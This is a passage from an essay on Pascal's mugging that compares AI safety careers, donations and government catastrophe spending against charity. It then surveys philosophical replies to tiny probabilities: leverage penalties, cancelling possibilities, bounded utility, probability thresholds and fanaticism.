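Someone replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that people wouldn't normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with those odds if the tickets were worth more than they cost. They also don't call it Pascalian to vote, fight in a war or campaign for a policy that might prevent a nuclear one. The commenter answered that it depends on how much of one's life is at stake. Voting is fine because it takes little time or effort, and working on nuclear policy alongside other things is fine too, but devoting a whole career to it would be Pascalian. Soldiers and campaigners may also have reasons that don't depend on changing the final result, such as a sense of duty.

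That is a consistent attitude to risk, and many people probably share it. But it limits how much a person will stake on long odds, and they can hold it without thinking the odds are negligible. It also counts against many careers that most people admire.

Someone choosing a career can compare AI safety work with giving to charity. The charities that GiveWell recommends save a life for roughly $5,000. A person who gave them $10,000 a year for 40 years would save about 80 lives, and could be fairly sure of it. In the worked example, the AI safety career saves 8,000 lives in expectation, a hundred times as many. If the work achieves a hundredth as much, it also saves 80 in expectation, but with a 99.999999% chance of saving nobody. Many people would then prefer to give to GiveWell's charities, and could explain why without the idea of a Pascal's mugging.

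### Giving money

A small donor has a lower chance of making a difference. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a cautious lower bound, that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional, a $10,000 donation would have a one in ten billion chance. They admit that people rarely act on probabilities that low. The nearest example they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason.

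At that rate, the $10,000 saves 0.8 of a life in expectation among people alive today, while the same money would save two lives through GiveWell's charities. So on this cautious estimate, donating to AI safety is the better choice only if the donor also counts future generations, and then the argument starts to resemble the mugger's. If $1 billion bought ten times as much safety, the donation would save eight lives in expectation and would be the better choice even without counting future generations. One commenter on the lower bound knew of nobody working to prevent catastrophe who thought $1 billion would achieve so little.

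Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust the judgement that the spending is worthwhile for society, and to distrust intuitions about one donor's tiny share of it. One reason to agree is that the 10,000 people in the worked example together remove a percentage point of risk, and if each of them refused because one in a million is too small, nobody would remove any. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* similarly objects to treating one person's low chance of making a difference as a reason not to work on AI risk. The mugger can't use this argument, because if 10,000 Pascals each paid a different mugger, the chance that any mugger kept his word would still be about one in a trillion.

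### Government policy

A government can pay for the whole effort, so it doesn't have to divide the benefit into tiny shares. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Thornley, who wrote the story about God's coin, argues here that the measures are worth paying for even if future generations don't matter at all. He and Carl Shulman expect them to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then apply the methods that US agencies use for road safety:

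- reduction in each American's risk of death: about 0.055 percentage points
- expected American lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- value at $7 million per life: $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost, and a one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk is far too large to be Pascalian. But the 0.1-point figure is the authors' own judgement and covers all three dangers. AI safety and governance account for at most about $10 billion of the spending, so the result does not show how much a government should spend on AI alone.

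The economist Charles Jones studied that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), also ignoring future generations. He ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

In the other third, the best amount was almost always zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The government should then spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the government should spend nothing, even though the risk would still be 1%.

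## What to do when a probability really is tiny

Miles's answer doesn't help someone who has looked at the evidence and concluded that the relevant probability is tiny. They may think that AI is almost certainly safe, or that nothing they do has a realistic chance of changing the outcome. If they maximise expected utility, a large enough future can still outweigh those odds. They need a reason to refuse the mugger, preferably one that doesn't also make them ignore ordinary risks.

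Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle tiny probabilities, and two cases help to compare them. In Bostrom's case, a mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, and Pascal gives him one chance in 10¹⁶ of delivering. In the other, a career has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people.

### Balfour's pint

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a version of the mugging without magic. In a pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and that it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so one more pint will keep the power on until the vaccine is ready. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion of being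 real. If it is real, he gives the rest of the story one chance in a million.

- probability that the pint saves humanity: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵
- future lives at stake: 10¹⁶
- expected lives saved: 10

Pascal then points out that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause. He puts the chance at 99%, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. That is still a lot for £2, so he buys the drink.

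Bostrom's mugger can name any reward he likes, which is a good reason to distrust him. Balfour's mugger instead takes his figure of ten quadrillion lives from published estimates, including Bostrom's own. His story involves plagues, vaccines and unpaid bills, which all exist, so Pascal can't dismiss it for breaking the laws of nature. He also can't object that the reward grew after he named his odds.

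The fixed prize is also a weakness, because the mugger can't raise it if Pascal becomes more sceptical. GiveWell's charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so giving them £2 saves about one two-thousandth of a life, and the pint looks 200 times better than the donation. If Pascal thought the story a thousand times less likely, the pint would be five times worse than the donation. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they give something a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁸.

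Balfour's mugger then raises a more worrying problem. Every action has some minute chance of destroying humanity, so Pascal faces the same dilemma even without a mugger. If he drives to the shop near an important diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. An expected utility maximiser would have to base even his grocery shopping on such chances.

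### Credence that falls as the promise grows

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. Pascal went first when he named a single probability for all promises. He should have kept to his earlier defence, which was to lower his degree of belief at least as fast as the reward grew.

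*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) tries out a formula of this kind. In its example, Pascal puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000). Multiplying that chance by *x* gives an expected gain of less than a millionth of a day, however large *x* is, so no promise would justify handing over his wallet.

But it is hard to say why credence should fall this fast. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. Most of Pascal's doubt is about whether the magic exists, and if it does, a quadrillion days may be no harder to provide than a thousand. The mugger can also change the offer. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he says that whenever he promises *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. If *x* is 100, the expected reward jumps to about 10²³ days.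 Pascal can put 2ˣ into his formula too, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that if the fate of *N* people depends on one person, hardly anyone can be that person, so before looking at any evidence, people should put their chance of being in that position at about 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal’s Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty. *N* lives multiplied by 1/*N* is one life, however large *N* is, so the mugger can't make his offer more attractive by naming a larger number. He can only do so by giving better evidence for his story.

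Yudkowsky worried that the penalty could make someone impossible to persuade. In his version, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and tears open the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still refuses. No experience could overcome odds of a googolplex to one, because it is always more likely that the victim is hallucinating. For the same reason, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted all the data if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

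At the scale of the known universe, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their future depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The penalty makes the prior probability of being one of those humans about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Yudkowsky could find no better rule than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty, though he was not happy with it.

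Pascal can keep his wallet if his credence in the mugger's promise falls as the promised reward grows. Yudkowsky would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, and at those odds Bostrom's offer is worth less than the one day Pascal would give up for it. The one-in-a-million career keeps its full value of 8,000 expected lives, provided that someone reached the one-in-a-million figure by weighing evidence, because that estimate already includes any penalty for the size of the payoff.

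### Rival possibilities that cancel out

Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. A passing stranger asks Pascal to imagine that he refuses the mugger, and that somebody else in the alley gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. Both stories are absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think the stranger's is less likely than the mugger's. The mugger has drawn his attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can ignore them once he notices equally good and equally likely ones on the other side.

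The mugger replies that he has at least given his word. Hiller and Hasan think his word should make no difference, because a being who could give out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for someone's wallet.

Yudkowsky objected that finite quantities cancel only if they match exactly, but a near match is enough for the offer in Bostrom's story. If Pascal gives the mugger and the rival benefactors about one chance in 10¹⁶ each, and the two probabilities differ by less than 1%, then paying gains him less than a day in expectation. But the mugger can multiply his offer by a million, and then the probabilities have to match a million times more closely to keep the gain that small.

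Balfour's Pascal tries the same reply about the shops. The one near the diplomatic building has calming blue packaging and the other has aggressive orange, so by keeping the blue shop in business he might soothe some future statesman. The mugger answers that the two risks aren't exactly equal, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide the matter. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, similarly calls it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that infinite rewards cancel in every case. Hiller and Hasan answer that at least some of Balfour's risks do cancel for Pascal, because he can't tell which risk is greater.

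They don't apply this to every small probability. Someone who steps away from a mugger is less likely to get hit, and no opposite possibility cancels that benefit. On this view, Pascal still keeps his wallet. The career's one-in-a-million chance of helping counts in full if there is evidence that the work is more likely to help than to harm, and counts for nothing if nobody can tell which is more likely.

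### The devil's trades

Those replies dispute the probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which the probabilities are given. God offers a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a ticket for ten times as long again, with a probability 0.1% lower, and keeps making offers on the same terms.

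| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 693 of them the ticket is slightly more likely to fail than to work, and after 50,000 its owner will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways out. One is to accept every trade in the series, which is fanaticism (they call it recklessness). Another is to refuse some trade along the way, which they call timidity. But anyone who refuses must be willing to give up any number of years, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in the odds.

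The remaining possibility is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. But someone with those preferences might pay a small fee for each trade, then another to get the first ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money. Giving up transitivity breaks the chain of comparisons, but it doesn't settle whether to pay the mugger or take the one-in-a-million career.

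### A ceiling on utility

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. Bostrom's Pascal had no such limit. With one, each addition to a good outcome is worth less as the outcome gets bigger, and the total never passes the limit.

The career's value depends greatly on where the limit is. Suppose utility rises in proportion to the good done, up to the value of eight billion full lives, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ days. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the best possible reward is then worth about 0.02 of a day, and Pascal refuses, but the career is still worth 8,000 lives. If the limit were a million lives, Pascal would also refuse, but the career would be worth only one life.

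The first of these limits gives attractive answers in both cases, but it would be strange to think that saving nine billion people is no better than saving eight billion. With a smoother curve, the problem appears elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. If ten billion years is already close enough to the limit, a person should refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so added one more second of misery on tails.

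A limit on the value of the whole world also makes today's choices depend on events nobody can change. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be near its limit, and ending extreme poverty would hardly improve it. A limit may still favor betting on a tiny probability. In a utopia with a long and happy history, helping everyone would add almost nothing. It might be better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if a conspiracy theory is true and the past was secretly terrible, since only then would there be much room for improvement.

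### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest rule is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. Any threshold above 10⁻¹⁵ is high enough to dismiss both Bostrom's mugger and Balfour's.

Monton argues that people live only once, so they can't rely on the common defence of expected value, which is that it gives the best results on average over many repetitions. Pascal would have to meet a new mugger every second for about 300 million years before he could expect one to keep his word. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. He thinks moral choices are different because countless people make them, so the long shots can succeed across the whole group.

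The more serious trouble is that a probability depends on how one describes the event. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the rule gives different answers when people divide up the same possibilities differently. Take a catastrophe with a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century:

- minutes in a century: about 53 million
- risk per minute: 0.01 ÷ 53 million, or roughly 1 in 5 billion

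Someone who ignores every probability below one in a billion would ignore the risk in each minute, and so never prepare for a danger whose total probability is ten million times their threshold. They could add up the minutes first, but then they have to decide what else to add up. One worker's one-in-a-million chance is part of the 1 in 100 chance that 10,000 workers have together.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. Someone using it ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties. If an earlier catastrophe is worse than a later one, a person with a threshold of one in a billion would ignore only the risk of a catastrophe in the first five minutes of the century.

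Even this version gives odd results near the threshold. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. And if the threshold is 0.00001, one should still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good, which is almost as fanatical. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to such fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

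The mugger gets nothing under any plausible threshold. The career is worth 8,000 lives if the threshold is one in a billion, but nothing if it is one in 100,000. The exact size of a small probability matters most under this rule, and nobody has a good argument for any particular threshold.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that everyone else is trying to avoid. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into a form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He says he finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

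Wilkinson's best argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know rather little. Suppose Pascal wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible, and is extremely unsure how much there was in the Indus Valley. Keeping the wallet adds one happy day for certain. That day lifts the world's total past a given level only if the total would otherwise be less than a day short of it. If Pascal's uncertainty is wide enough, this is less likely than the mugger keeping his word. Paying then gives a better chance of reaching each level that the mugger's reward could reach. With a suitable spread of uncertainty and a large enough reward, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every other level too. Wilkinson thinks Pascal should therefore pay.

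But suppose Pascal would refuse if he knew exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, whatever that turned out to be. He would then pay the mugger only because he hadn't done the archaeology, even though he knew in advance that it would change his mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. This is a good argument against timidity, but it works only if the uncertainty about the past is enormous. With a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and a wallet worth one day, the spread in Wilkinson's example has to be at least 10¹⁶ days.

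Fanaticism also has absurd results. If a tiny chance of a huge finite reward is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still, which leads back to Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value. They continue despite repeated failure because they can never be quite certain that the search is hopeless.

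Allowing for mistakes in the probability estimate doesn't help much. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, supposes that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If his instinct is to say 10⁻¹⁶, he should halve it, which cuts the expected value of Bostrom's offer from 100 days to 50, and he still pays. He should raise an instinctive estimate of 10⁻²⁰, which makes him more willing to pay the muggers who look least honest.

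So a fanatic pays the mugger, if not at the first offer then at a larger one. For a fanatic, the one-in-a-million career easily beats saving 80 lives for certain, but this does little to support work on AI safety, because a fanatic would also drop AI safety for any project with a much smaller chance of a sufficiently larger prize.

The problem remains for someone who is unsure whether utility has a limit. They might be 99% confident that it does, and weigh the two views by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that the unlimited view then determines the choice whenever the stakes are high enough, so the mugger only has to make a bigger promise. One way to avoid this is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be true and disregard the rest. Anyone who leans towards a limit or a threshold would then refuse the mugger, and would use that same view to judge what the career is worth.
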